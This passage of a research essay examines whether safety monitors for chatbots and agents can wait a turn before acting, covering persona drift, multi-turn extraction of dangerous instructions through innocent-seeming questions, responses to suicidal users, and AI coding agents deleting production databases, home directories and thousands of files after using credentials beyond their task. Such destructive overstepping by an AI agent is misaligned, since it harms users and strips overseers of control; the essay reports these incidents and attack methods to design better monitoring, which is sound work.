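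A one-turn delay at this point lets through perhaps one declaration of love from the chatbot. That may encourage the user, but a correction is still possible on the next turn, and a parasocial relationship (a one-sided attachment of the kind people form with celebrities) usually takes many such exchanges to develop. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a monitor suited to catching this gradual attachment, which scores the user's message and the chatbot's reply at every turn in light of the whole conversation.

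An assistant can also drift from its intended behavior. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes work by a different Li and colleagues (2024), who found that a model drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that this happens because the model pays less attention to its initial instructions as the conversation grows.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model drifts from its usual assistant character, using a direction in the model's internal activity that separates this character from others it can play. The experiment simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each kind of topic, with three open models. The models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about users' emotional problems or the nature of AI.

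The model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation, and much less on the model's position one turn earlier. This suggests that changing the subject can undo much of the model's drift, and that the drift is therefore easier to reverse than a user's delusion.

Fifteen turns may be too few to see drift in coding work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps, and found substantial drift in some models. The drift began almost at once in some and after tens of steps in others, while one model hardly changed. Replacing the long history with a summary did not reliably help, but a single reminder largely restored the intended manner.

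One more turn of drift therefore does little harm in itself if a reminder can reverse it. The danger is that the model will respond harmfully to the user's next request. In *The Assistant Axis*, models that had moved further from the assistant character on one turn tended to give more harmful replies on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Even if a reminder then restores the assistant's manner, it can't undo an answer or a command that the model has already sent.

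### When the last answer completes the harm

Delusion, dependence, drift and slow changes of opinion usually have no closure turn. Gaining a dangerous capability can have one, when someone splits a request for forbidden technical instructions into several questions that each look ordinary.

TurnGate is designed to block at exactly the turn where closure occurs. Shen and colleagues define closure as the point at which the conversation, including the reply about to be sent, would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal.

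A monitor earns full credit for blocking a conversation exactly at closure. If closure comes at turn 4, a block at turn 5 earns no credit, and a block at turn 2 earns half credit under the main scoring rule or a quarter under a stricter version.

To train and test the monitor, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 16,000 dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. They generated 20 dialogues from each of 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones that use similar technical language. For the harmful requests, an automated attacker looked for a series of innocent-seeming questions and changed its approach when the assistant refused. After each reply, a language model judged whether the answers so far were sufficient for the harmful goal. The dialogue ended at the first turn where they were judged sufficient, called the closure turn.

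TurnGate itself is a small model with 4 billion parameters. It first learned from the turn labels and then went through reinforcement learning, with rewards based on when it blocked. The results on dialogues from requests it had not seen in training were as follows:

| Monitor | Blocked exactly at closure | Blocked early | Late | Harmless dialogues passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
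| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 84.0% |
| Same base model, trained without turn labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted to judge each exchange | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The harmful dialogues end at closure, so "late" here means that the monitor never blocked the dialogue. The model trained without turn labels has the fewest of these failures, but only because it blocks so readily that it also stops 39% of harmless dialogues. Llama Guard lets nearly all dialogues through, both harmful and harmless.

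Suppose TurnGate waited one turn after every alarm before blocking. The 41.4% of harmful dialogues that it blocked exactly at closure would then be blocked late, because the completing reply would go out during the wait. Together with the 17.7% that were already late, they would bring the late share to 59.1%. Blocks that came one turn early would fall exactly at closure, and earlier blocks would still be in time. The delay would therefore preserve some useful answers in the remaining 40.9%, but it would more than triple the share of attackers who get what they want. If the second look could also cancel an alarm, the late share could be even higher.

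Could fewer false alarms make up for this? At best, the delay would prevent every false block, which means 16.6% of harmless dialogues. Let p be the share of dialogues that are harmful and L the loss from a completed harm, with F as before. Leaving aside the extra answers that early blocks would let through, waiting pays only if

0.166(1 − p)F > 0.414pL.

If a completed harm is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, p has to be below about 0.04%, or one dialogue in 2,500. The real limit would be lower, because many harmless technical conversations would still look suspicious a turn later. Harmful dialogues may well be that rare on a general chat service, but a monitor that stopped one in six harmless technical conversations would hardly be usable there. Holding the reply for a slower second check could also remove some of those false blocks.

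TurnGate's timing isn't accurate enough for a selective delay, though that approach sounds more promising. The monitor would have to wait when closure is several turns off and act when it is near. Of the harmful dialogues TurnGate blocked, it acted at the closure turn in only half. If the reported average distance of 1.02 turns covers only the blocked dialogues, its early blocks came about two turns too soon.

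The monitor's timing gets worse on unfamiliar subjects. A version trained only on chemistry blocked 26.9% of cybersecurity dialogues exactly at closure and missed 50.3%, so a one-turn delay would raise the share blocked late or missed to about 77%. Persistence also helps attackers. In live tests, the automated attacker succeeded on 26% of harmful requests within five attempts and on nearly 68% within 25. As with delusions, clearing a monitor's earlier alarms when a new conversation starts discards useful evidence.

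### How far to trust the closure labels

All of these figures depend on labels made by a language model. Shen and colleagues used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check that each dialogue was sufficient at the marked turn and insufficient one turn earlier. This should catch many careless errors, but both models could make the same mistake, such as accepting a procedure that reads well but would fail in a laboratory. Shen and colleagues describe no check by chemists or security specialists.

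In the chat-log study, the labeling model matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.566, where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.613 among the human raters themselves. When two researchers read every message that the model had labeled as suicidal or violent, they confirmed 85% of the suicidal labels but only 62% of the violent ones. The study's labels mostly concern what a single message expresses. Deciding whether several technical answers add up to a working capability seems harder, so closure labels could be less accurate, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

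The closure turn also depends on who is asking, a problem that no better judge can solve. A trained chemist may need only the last two answers of a series that a beginner needs in full. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the labels estimates. For an expert, closure may come before the marked turn, so some blocks counted as early may have been on time, and some counted as exact may have been too late. An operator who worries mainly about skilled attackers should treat TurnGate's early blocks more leniently than the scoring does.

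Such labeling errors do little to weaken the case against a uniform delay. Suppose that one label in five is a turn too late among the dialogues blocked exactly at the marked turn. The blocks in that fifth of dialogues then came after closure, which raises TurnGate's late share without a delay by 8.3 percentage points, from 17.7% to 26%. If one label in five is instead a turn too early, a delayed block would still be in time in those dialogues, and the late share with a delay falls from 59% to about 51%. The delay would do no damage only if the label were at least a turn too early in every dialogue blocked exactly at the marked turn.

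## When a user discloses suicidal intent

Suicidal thoughts can build over weeks of conversation, but a person may go from deciding to acting within minutes. How long a monitor can safely wait therefore depends on the intervention. Waiting a turn to ask about suicide has very little benefit, and the monitor may not get another chance to ask. If the intervention is a call to the police, however, waiting a turn may avoid sending armed officers to someone who was never in danger.

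### What one more turn can lose

Suppose a user who has been describing a bad month writes that everyone would be better off without them. The monitor's score crosses the threshold, but the monitor waits another turn, so the assistant replies as it would have without the monitor.

The user may not write again. Many conversations end after a single exchange, and someone who has just admitted something painful and received a bland answer has little reason to stay.

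The model's reply can also do harm. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations and found that leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But most models still helped too readily with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. If a reply contains information that would help someone end their life, the harm is done once the user receives it. A monitor should hold that reply at once, whatever it decides about the rest of the conversation.

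Other replies do harm by pushing the user away. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk, which is the opposite of clinical best practice. The paper suggests that other models may do the same, but its result covers only this one. If the result holds more widely, the assistant is most likely to close the conversation when the monitor needs another message.

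### From decision to attempt

Researchers have estimated how much time there is to intervene by asking people who survived a suicide attempt how long before it they had decided to act. *Characteristics of impulsive suicide attempts and attempters* (Simon, Swann and colleagues, 2001) covers 153 people aged 13 to 34 whose attempts had nearly killed them. In that group, 24% said less than five minutes had passed between deciding and attempting. Another 47% said an hour or less, according to Means Matter, a Harvard website on suicide prevention, so about seven in ten acted within an hour of deciding.

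Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 74.4% said they made the attempt within ten minutes of deciding to, and 47.6% said they made it within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that episode. A smaller group had been thinking about it for a day or more.

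Later work gives somewhat longer times. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters* (Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues) reports a median of 30 minutes for the whole process among people in India who had attempted suicide, with the middle half of cases running from 5 minutes to 2 hours. ScienceAlert describes a study in which most people had intervals of either less than five minutes or more than three hours. An average would describe neither group well, and a monitor has no obvious way to tell from one message which group a user belongs to.

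All of these figures come from survivors' recollections. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that patients may play down or exaggerate what happened, and that fatal attempts may develop differently. Their sample also leaves out anyone who told a friend in time and never made the attempt, which could make the process look shorter and harder to interrupt than it is.

Even when the final interval is short, there may have been earlier warning. About two-thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before. During the final episode, 63 of the 82 had contact with someone, usually by telephone. Sixteen of them said they wanted to die, and 25 felt they had given at least a hint. A monitor that reacts only to explicit statements would probably miss many people who are trying to tell someone.

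If each exchange takes two minutes, a one-turn delay takes a fifth of a ten-minute interval. If the user puts the phone down, the delay can take the whole interval. An operator who allows any delay here should therefore set a limit in minutes as well as in turns.

### What chatbots do after recognizing a crisis

Waiting would be less dangerous if the assistant reliably handled the disclosure well by itself. In the most detailed test of this, *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Scale AI compared 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages. The user writes one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

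Each conversation has its own checklist of what a good reply should do. A language model drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted items, added many of their own, and weighted each item by importance. In the longer conversations, the model under test wrote every reply, but a panel of three language models graded only the last one.

The median model met 71.4% of the weighted items, and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Models were much better at avoiding harmful content (median score 94.5%) than at pointing to specific resources (70.3%) or de-escalating (46.0%).

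In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognized the crisis, its last reply missed at least one step toward outside help that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. The advice in these conversations was usually vague or incomplete rather than absent. Of the 200 that Rein and colleagues examined closely, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. Only 5.5% offered none, which is about 2% of all the crises that models recognized.

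Replies also barely improved as the danger grew. Models scored 70.0% when the user was planning to act and 71.9% when the user was already acting. Relying on the assistant to respond to urgency is therefore a poor substitute for using a monitor.

Rein and colleagues also showed models their own replies, each paired with one that met an item the model had missed, and asked which was better to send. Most of the points the models lost were for items they could apply correctly when told about them but did not otherwise favor. Where the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations justified leaving it out. The models may sometimes be right, since the test doesn't establish whose clinical judgment is better. But an operator who wants every user at risk to see a crisis line should have the product display it rather than leave the choice to the assistant.

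Models scored 68.5% in longer conversations and 74.2% in shorter ones. This gap can't be taken as the effect of a delay, because the longer conversations may be harder or have more demanding checklists. Rein and colleagues tried to find the turn at which replies got worse, but dropped the analysis because clinicians' turn-by-turn labels agreed barely more than they would by chance. The user's messages were also fixed in advance, so a poor reply could not make the user despair or leave.

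Detecting when a user's risk first shows is also difficult. In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) built 600 dialogues from Reddit posts, covering suicide, self-harm, abuse and assault. Mental health professionals marked an "alert" at the first ambiguous sign of a crisis and a "confirm" where the kind of crisis became explicit. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 70% for finding the right labels somewhere in a dialogue, but 57% when it also had to identify the exact turn. The weakest model scored 31% on the exact turn.

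A label one turn off counts as an error in this test, so many of these errors may be small. Even a small error matters if the monitor also waits, because a monitor that notices a crisis one turn late and then waits another turn is two turns late. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a separate test in which the company Mpathic ran 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. The six major models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled with risk that was subtle or emerged slowly.

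Of the 226 dialogues with an alert, 203 also had a confirm. This seems to favor waiting for a confirm, but Byun and colleagues started mostly from posts about real crises, and far fewer ambiguous remarks would be followed by a confirm in ordinary conversations. It is more useful to know that 214 of the 417 dialogues with a confirm had no alert, so in about half of the explicit cases nothing ambiguous came first. In those cases, a monitor that always requires two signals would wait a turn even after the user had plainly stated suicidal intent.

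### Why a strong response to every alarm does harm

None of this justifies sending help to a user's home whenever the score crosses a threshold. OpenAI estimated in fall 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations in a given week with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). With 900 million users, that would be 1.35 million people a week.

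Suppose a monitor catches 92% of these users, the share of crises that the small specialized model in *aipsy-judge* (2026) detected, and raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else in a week. Suppose also that a human reviewer then confirms 90% of the real cases and, by mistake, 5% of the false alarms. The last three rates are assumptions, apart from the 92%. For every million users, one week looks like this:

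| Stage | Users who disclosed intent | Other users | Share of cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| After the first alarm | 1,380 | 9,985 | 12% |
| After human review | 1,242 | 499 | 71% |

If the company alerted a relative after every first alarm, about 88 of every 100 alerts would be mistakes. Review removes most of these mistaken alerts but raises the number of missed cases from 120 to 258.

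The 1% is also a high estimate for a single turn, since it covers a whole week of messages. Switching models could also raise the number of alarms by about half. In *aipsy-judge*, three large models agreed on most individual items, but they flagged 16.2%, 12.0% and 10.7% of the same 3,000 items as crises.

Even a correct alarm doesn't show that an attempt is near. Melzer, Forkmann and Teismann (2024), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, note that recent meta-analyses found the accuracy of suicide prediction "alarmingly poor." This is partly because traditional risk factors are little help in predicting when an attempt will happen, so several researchers have turned to short-term warning signs instead. A stated intention is much better evidence than a risk factor, but a monitor probably still can't identify which few of the 1,380 people are in danger tonight.

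Another risk is that people stop confiding. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025. For months she had told ChatGPT what she had not told her parents, her best friend or, as far as her mother knows, her therapist. ChatGPT suggested 988, the US crisis lifeline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

Her case supports arguments both for and against outside contact. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people with suicidal intent need a connection to a trained human, which a suggested phone number does not guarantee. Rottenberg's mother believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Yet Rottenberg might have disclosed nothing to a chatbot known for calling the police. One case cannot show what a different response would have done, and the number of users who would stop disclosing suicidal intent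 is perhaps the most important unknown in setting the threshold for outside contact.

Blocking the conversation is no safer. One model in DistressBench returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter, and those users got no support. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations that showed a pattern of escalation but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. Forced hospital care also carries risk. Emanuel and colleagues found that it raised deaths among patients whom some physicians would commit and others would not.

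### Different steps, different thresholds

The argument for acting at once and the argument against over-reacting mostly concern different actions. A monitor can therefore have several thresholds. Let r be the harm done by taking a step mistakenly, divided by the harm that the same step prevents when it is justified. With p as the probability that the step is justified, the earlier rule for acting without a second look becomes

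p > r/(1 + r).

The values of r below are illustrative:

| Step | r | Take the step when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicide and show a crisis line | 0.01 | 1% |
| Notify a person the user has chosen | 0.5 | 33% |
| Call emergency services | 2 | 67% |

After the first alarm, p is 12%, which is easily high enough to justify asking a question and showing a crisis line, but not notifying anyone. After review, p is 71%, which is high enough to justify a notification. The result doesn't depend much on the exact values. When p is 12%, asking is justified as long as r for asking is below about 0.14, and notifying is not justified as long as r for notifying is above about 0.14.

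An emergency call needs a separate estimate, because p must then be the probability of immediate danger, not of a disclosure. If one in ten of the people who disclose intent were in immediate danger, p would be about 7% after review. But when a message describes a plan for tonight or an attempt in progress, the monitor already has the confirmation it would be waiting for, so waiting another turn would gain almost nothing.

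Asking at once also removes much of the reason for a one-turn delay. The waiting inequality favors delay when the next turn is likely to clear the user, and a direct question makes that turn more informative. If the user was quoting a song, they will probably say so. Deisenhammer and colleagues conclude that it is better to ask a troubled person about suicide too often than too rarely, though their advice is for friends and family.

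Some people will deny suicidal thoughts because they are ashamed or afraid of what the company will do, so a "no" should lower the score without clearing it. A user who doesn't answer has given no evidence of being safe. The question should come with an invitation to keep talking, because giving a phone number and then refusing to continue would repeat the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues observed.

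*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) uses a four-step crisis protocol to grade AI psychotherapists: assess the risk, de-escalate, recommend emergency services and request a human consultation. The assistant can take the first three steps in a single reply, and only the fourth involves another person. Recommending emergency services is a mild step that the user can ignore, so it belongs with the crisis line in the first row of the table, while calling those services without the user's agreement belongs in the last row.

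This division depends heavily on the immediate reply, which is where current models are weakest. Asking a direct question at a 1% threshold achieves little if the assistant then handles the answer badly.

### What state laws require

Two of the first state laws on the subject require only the mildest of these steps. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars companies from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Companies must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made.

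New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to show a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. Both laws cover companion chatbots, so a general assistant falls under them only if it meets their definitions.

As enacted, neither law requires a company to contact relatives or emergency services, and neither specifies a number of turns. But under both, the user's expression of suicidal thoughts triggers the referral. A company that withheld the crisis line until the user had expressed such thoughts twice would have trouble showing that it complied with either law.

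### ChatGPT's trusted contact

OpenAI has deployed a version of the later, confirmed step. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user name one other adult for ChatGPT to alert if the user may be at serious risk. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can already receive similar alerts.

When the automated monitor detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person directly and suggests ways to begin. Trained staff then review the conversation. If they agree the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in with the user. The message includes no quotations or transcript.

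Several of these choices reduce the harm of a mistake. The user picked the contact, a person has checked the alarm, and the contact learns very little about what the user wrote. This lowers r and makes a notification reasonable at a lower probability than, for example, a call to an employer or the police. However, if the user is told first and doesn't want the alert sent, they may stop writing, and users can remove their contact at any time.

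ChatGPT's trusted contact feature works only for users who set it up beforehand. The contact has to accept an invitation, so the feature may not be active in time if a crisis starts the same evening the user sets it up. It also isn't available in business or school workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

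OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour, and it tells users that the feature is not an emergency service. For someone like Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT for months, an alert would have been about as useful an hour later. But about seven in ten of the people Simon and colleagues studied had acted within an hour of deciding, and three-quarters of the Innsbruck patients within ten minutes. If a user decides during the conversation, the alert may well come too late, and even a prompt alert helps only if the contact sees it. In the fastest crises, ChatGPT's next reply may be the only help that arrives in time.

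## When an agent is about to take an action that cannot be undone

In a chat, a one-turn delay usually lasts as long as the user takes to write another message. An agent doesn't wait for the user between actions, so one request can set off dozens of tool calls in a minute. The monitor therefore has to check calls that could do lasting harm before they run, and the operator has to know which calls those are.

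### How fast agents act

In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) timed a small, fast model, GPT-5.4 mini, as it debugged open-source programs. Over five runs of 7 to 32 actions, the median gap between actions was 1.53 seconds, and 90% of gaps were at most 2.33 seconds. At the median pace, the agent would take about 39 actions in the minute that a person might need to read an alert and respond. According to a correction to the paper, agents built on frontier models act more slowly. But even at a tenth of the speed, an agent would take about four actions in that minute.

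An agent's pace can also make a monitor unreliable if the monitor lets old evidence fade with clock time. One monitor that Modgil tested adds 0.15 to its score for each error the agent encounters, halves the score every 150 seconds, and raises an alarm at 0.7. With 1.53 seconds between actions, the score keeps 99.3% of its value from one action to the next, so five errors in a row set off the alarm. If the score reaches its maximum of 1, it takes 77 seconds, or about 50 actions without an error, to fall below the threshold. With a minute between actions, the score keeps only 76%. Even an agent that fails at every step then can't push the score above 0.15/(1 − 0.76), or about 0.62, so it never sets off the alarm.

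Modgil replayed 20 recorded coding runs with different gaps between the actions. With no gap, the monitor crossed its threshold in all 20 runs and then stayed in alarm almost constantly. With gaps of a minute or more, it never raised an alarm. Modgil also tested a CUSUM (a cumulative sum, which adds up evidence action by action and never falls below zero), and it gave the same 26 alarms at every pace. A monitor should therefore discount older evidence according to how many actions have passed, not how many seconds. Clock time still matters for things such as how long a backup lasts or how quickly a reviewer answers.

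Counting an agent's actions instead of conversational turns doesn't settle when a monitor should interrupt. In Modgil's earlier work, three trained annotators agreed on when to interrupt an agent only slightly more often than chance would predict. The effect of the next action, and whether anyone could reverse it, are a firmer basis for deciding.

### Four classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tools into five classes by what recovery would take. Four are enough to decide whether a check can wait:

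| Class | Example | Can the check wait one turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Listing the files in a folder | Usually, if a check covers anything the agent sends out later |
| Reversible change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Yes, if the copy is complete |
| Reversible for a while | Moving a file to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days | Yes, if someone will notice in time |
| Permanent | Deleting the only copy, paying, publishing, disclosing a password | No |

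Waghmare and Sufi count a change as fully restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. By this standard, publishing is permanent even if the agent can delete the post, because people may already have read it. A payment is also best treated as permanent, because a refund may depend on the recipient and may not undo every consequence.

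Even reading can be risky, because an agent that has read confidential data can leak it in its next message or in the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the operator has approved the destination. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) goes further with a benchmark in which reading something changes what the agent can do later.

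How fully an action can be undone can also depend on the circumstances. Saving a version of a program with the tool Git is normally reversible, but Waghmare and Sufi found that the standard way to undo it loses information if the agent was partway through merging two versions. They also closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

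A fixed list of safe and dangerous tools is unreliable. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools, 62% as read-only and 21.5% as irreversible. When one of them reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help, the new rating matched the original for only 75, and it was more serious for 67 of the other 73. Their software treats unrecognized tools as irreversible, which is sensible when the labels are this uncertain.

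### Three deletions

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database (the live one its customers depend on) on April 24, 2026. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account. The coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. It then took these steps:

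1. It ran into a login problem and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
2. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete data.
3. It sent Railway a single delete command, and the production data was gone. The deletion took nine seconds.

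A check was needed between the second and third steps. A monitor could have let the agent read the token and waited a turn, but only if it then held the delete command. While the command was held, a harmless lookup could have shown whether the production system was using the volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, but the deletion was not limited to staging.

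The route the agent took also made a reversible action permanent. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee gives the same explanation for a volume that another customer had lost on April 13. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface, so the command that destroyed PocketOS's data can now be undone within that time.

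In December 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac during a routine cleanup. Willison (2025) quotes the command: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, and the last is the user's home directory. According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the user lost documents, family photos and the stored passwords that Claude Code needed to log in. Neither the request nor the first three items would have looked suspicious, so only a check that read the whole command before it ran would have helped.

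In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, although the developer had told it to change only a test copy. The evidence is thin, because the report comes from a Reddit post that the developer later deleted, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the deletion to a directory junction, a Windows link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another. A check based only on the command's text might have approved the command because its path appeared to be inside the test copy. The check needed to follow the link and identify the files the command would reach.

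If that deletion ran at a steady rate, stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of the files. A monitor that runs alongside an agent can therefore help with a long deletion, but not with a single command that takes effect immediately.

The text of a command can also change before it runs. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex describes a command that was meant for a small temporary folder but apparently deleted the whole workspace after passing through two command interpreters. The check should therefore happen as close as possible to the system that carries out the command.

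### What an undo can restore

Undo mechanisms make waiting safer because they allow an action to be reversed after the monitor checks again. The simplest is a snapshot, a copy of the data from just before the change. But restoring a snapshot can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a second edit in a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all four test files. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change, preserved the later edit. When both edits touched the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

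The same happened with a database. Dropping a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased a row that someone had added later. A snapshot is therefore a much better safeguard for a delay of one turn than for a delay of a day, when more people may have built on the change.

The agent must also be unable to delete the snapshot. On November 4, 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes after a request to renumber pages. The professor, William Baude, recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross notes that Dropbox kept its version history where Claude couldn't reach it. Backups can also be incomplete. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test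 one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). If the system can't confirm that it has saved a copy, it should treat the action as permanent, as Waghmare and Sufi's software does.

Staging changes avoids having to restore anything, because no change takes effect until someone approves it. Railway's dashboard collects an agent's or user's changes into a list, which a person can review and edit before deploying. The monitor can then look at several turns together while the live system is unchanged. This works only if every route to the system goes through staging, and PocketOS's agent used a route that did not.

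A delayed delete works in a similar way, but it can still cause an outage. During Railway's 48-hour window, the data still exists but nobody can use it normally, according to *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. Administrators receive an email with a link that cancels the deletion. If the monitor waits, the added harm is then an outage instead of a lost database. That is much better, but may still be serious for a hospital or a shop.

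Delayed sending holds back an email or a payment while the agent continues other work. This combines the main benefits of a hold and a one-turn delay, because the monitor sees new evidence before anything leaves the system. The length of the delay should depend on when the monitor takes its second look as well as on elapsed time. A ten-second delay covers about six actions at the pace Modgil measured, but it ends too soon if the agent's next action takes a minute. Delayed sending also can't help when the agent needs a reply to continue.

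None of these mechanisms can make someone forget a secret. Changing a leaked password prevents later use of it but doesn't retrieve data that someone has already copied. The mechanisms also can't restore lost time. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway eventually recovered all of PocketOS's data. By then, Crane had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and customers had arrived on a Saturday morning at rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

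### What a check before the call can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out the limits of a check that decides on each call before the call runs. Suppose the check remembers what the agent has done and always answers factual questions correctly. Ray proves that it can enforce a rule without disturbing compliant agents only if every violation becomes certain at some particular call. A daily limit on payments meets this condition, because the check can keep a running total and block the payment that would push the total over the limit.

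An immediate decision to allow or block a payment cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation, however accurate the monitor is. When the agent proposes the payment, nobody knows yet whether the confirmation will follow. If the monitor allows the payment, it can't take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A system that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives avoids this problem, so delayed sending can enforce rules that no immediate decision can.

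Real checks make mistakes, for example about whether an email contains private information. For any given miss rate, the available evidence sets a minimum rate of false blocks, and Ray shows that no combination of rules using the same evidence can go below it. More evidence can lower that minimum. An agent's check can often get new evidence during a hold by looking up, for example, which system uses a volume or how many files a command would delete, which gives it an advantage over a check on a chat reply.

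Checking one call at a time still misses harm that an agent assembles from permitted steps. An agent may be allowed to read a database password and to send a report, but putting the password in the report is a leak. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up shifts in the model's internal state over the whole run and inserts a warning before the next action when the total crosses a threshold.

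In tests where every turn advanced the attack, the monitor flagged every attack and 12% of harmless runs, and the attack success rate fell from 84% to 25%. When the attacker hid a few instructions in otherwise ordinary work, the rate fell only from 97% to 52%. The monitor adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, which would slow an agent working at Modgil's median pace by roughly 9% to 37%. It also needs access to the model's internal state, so a company that rents its model may be unable to use it.

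### Whether models notice that an action is permanent

An external check would matter less if agents reliably stopped before permanent actions. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed mainly in whether the action was reversible, such as moving a file to the trash versus deleting it permanently. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. There were only 12 such pairs, and some also differed in other ways, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

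All ten models asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for approval in 47.5% of cases when judging, but when it carried out the same tasks with tools, it stopped to ask the user anything in only 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action in advance, so Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. Still, operators can't rely on a model's answers about hypothetical deletions to predict how it will handle real ones.

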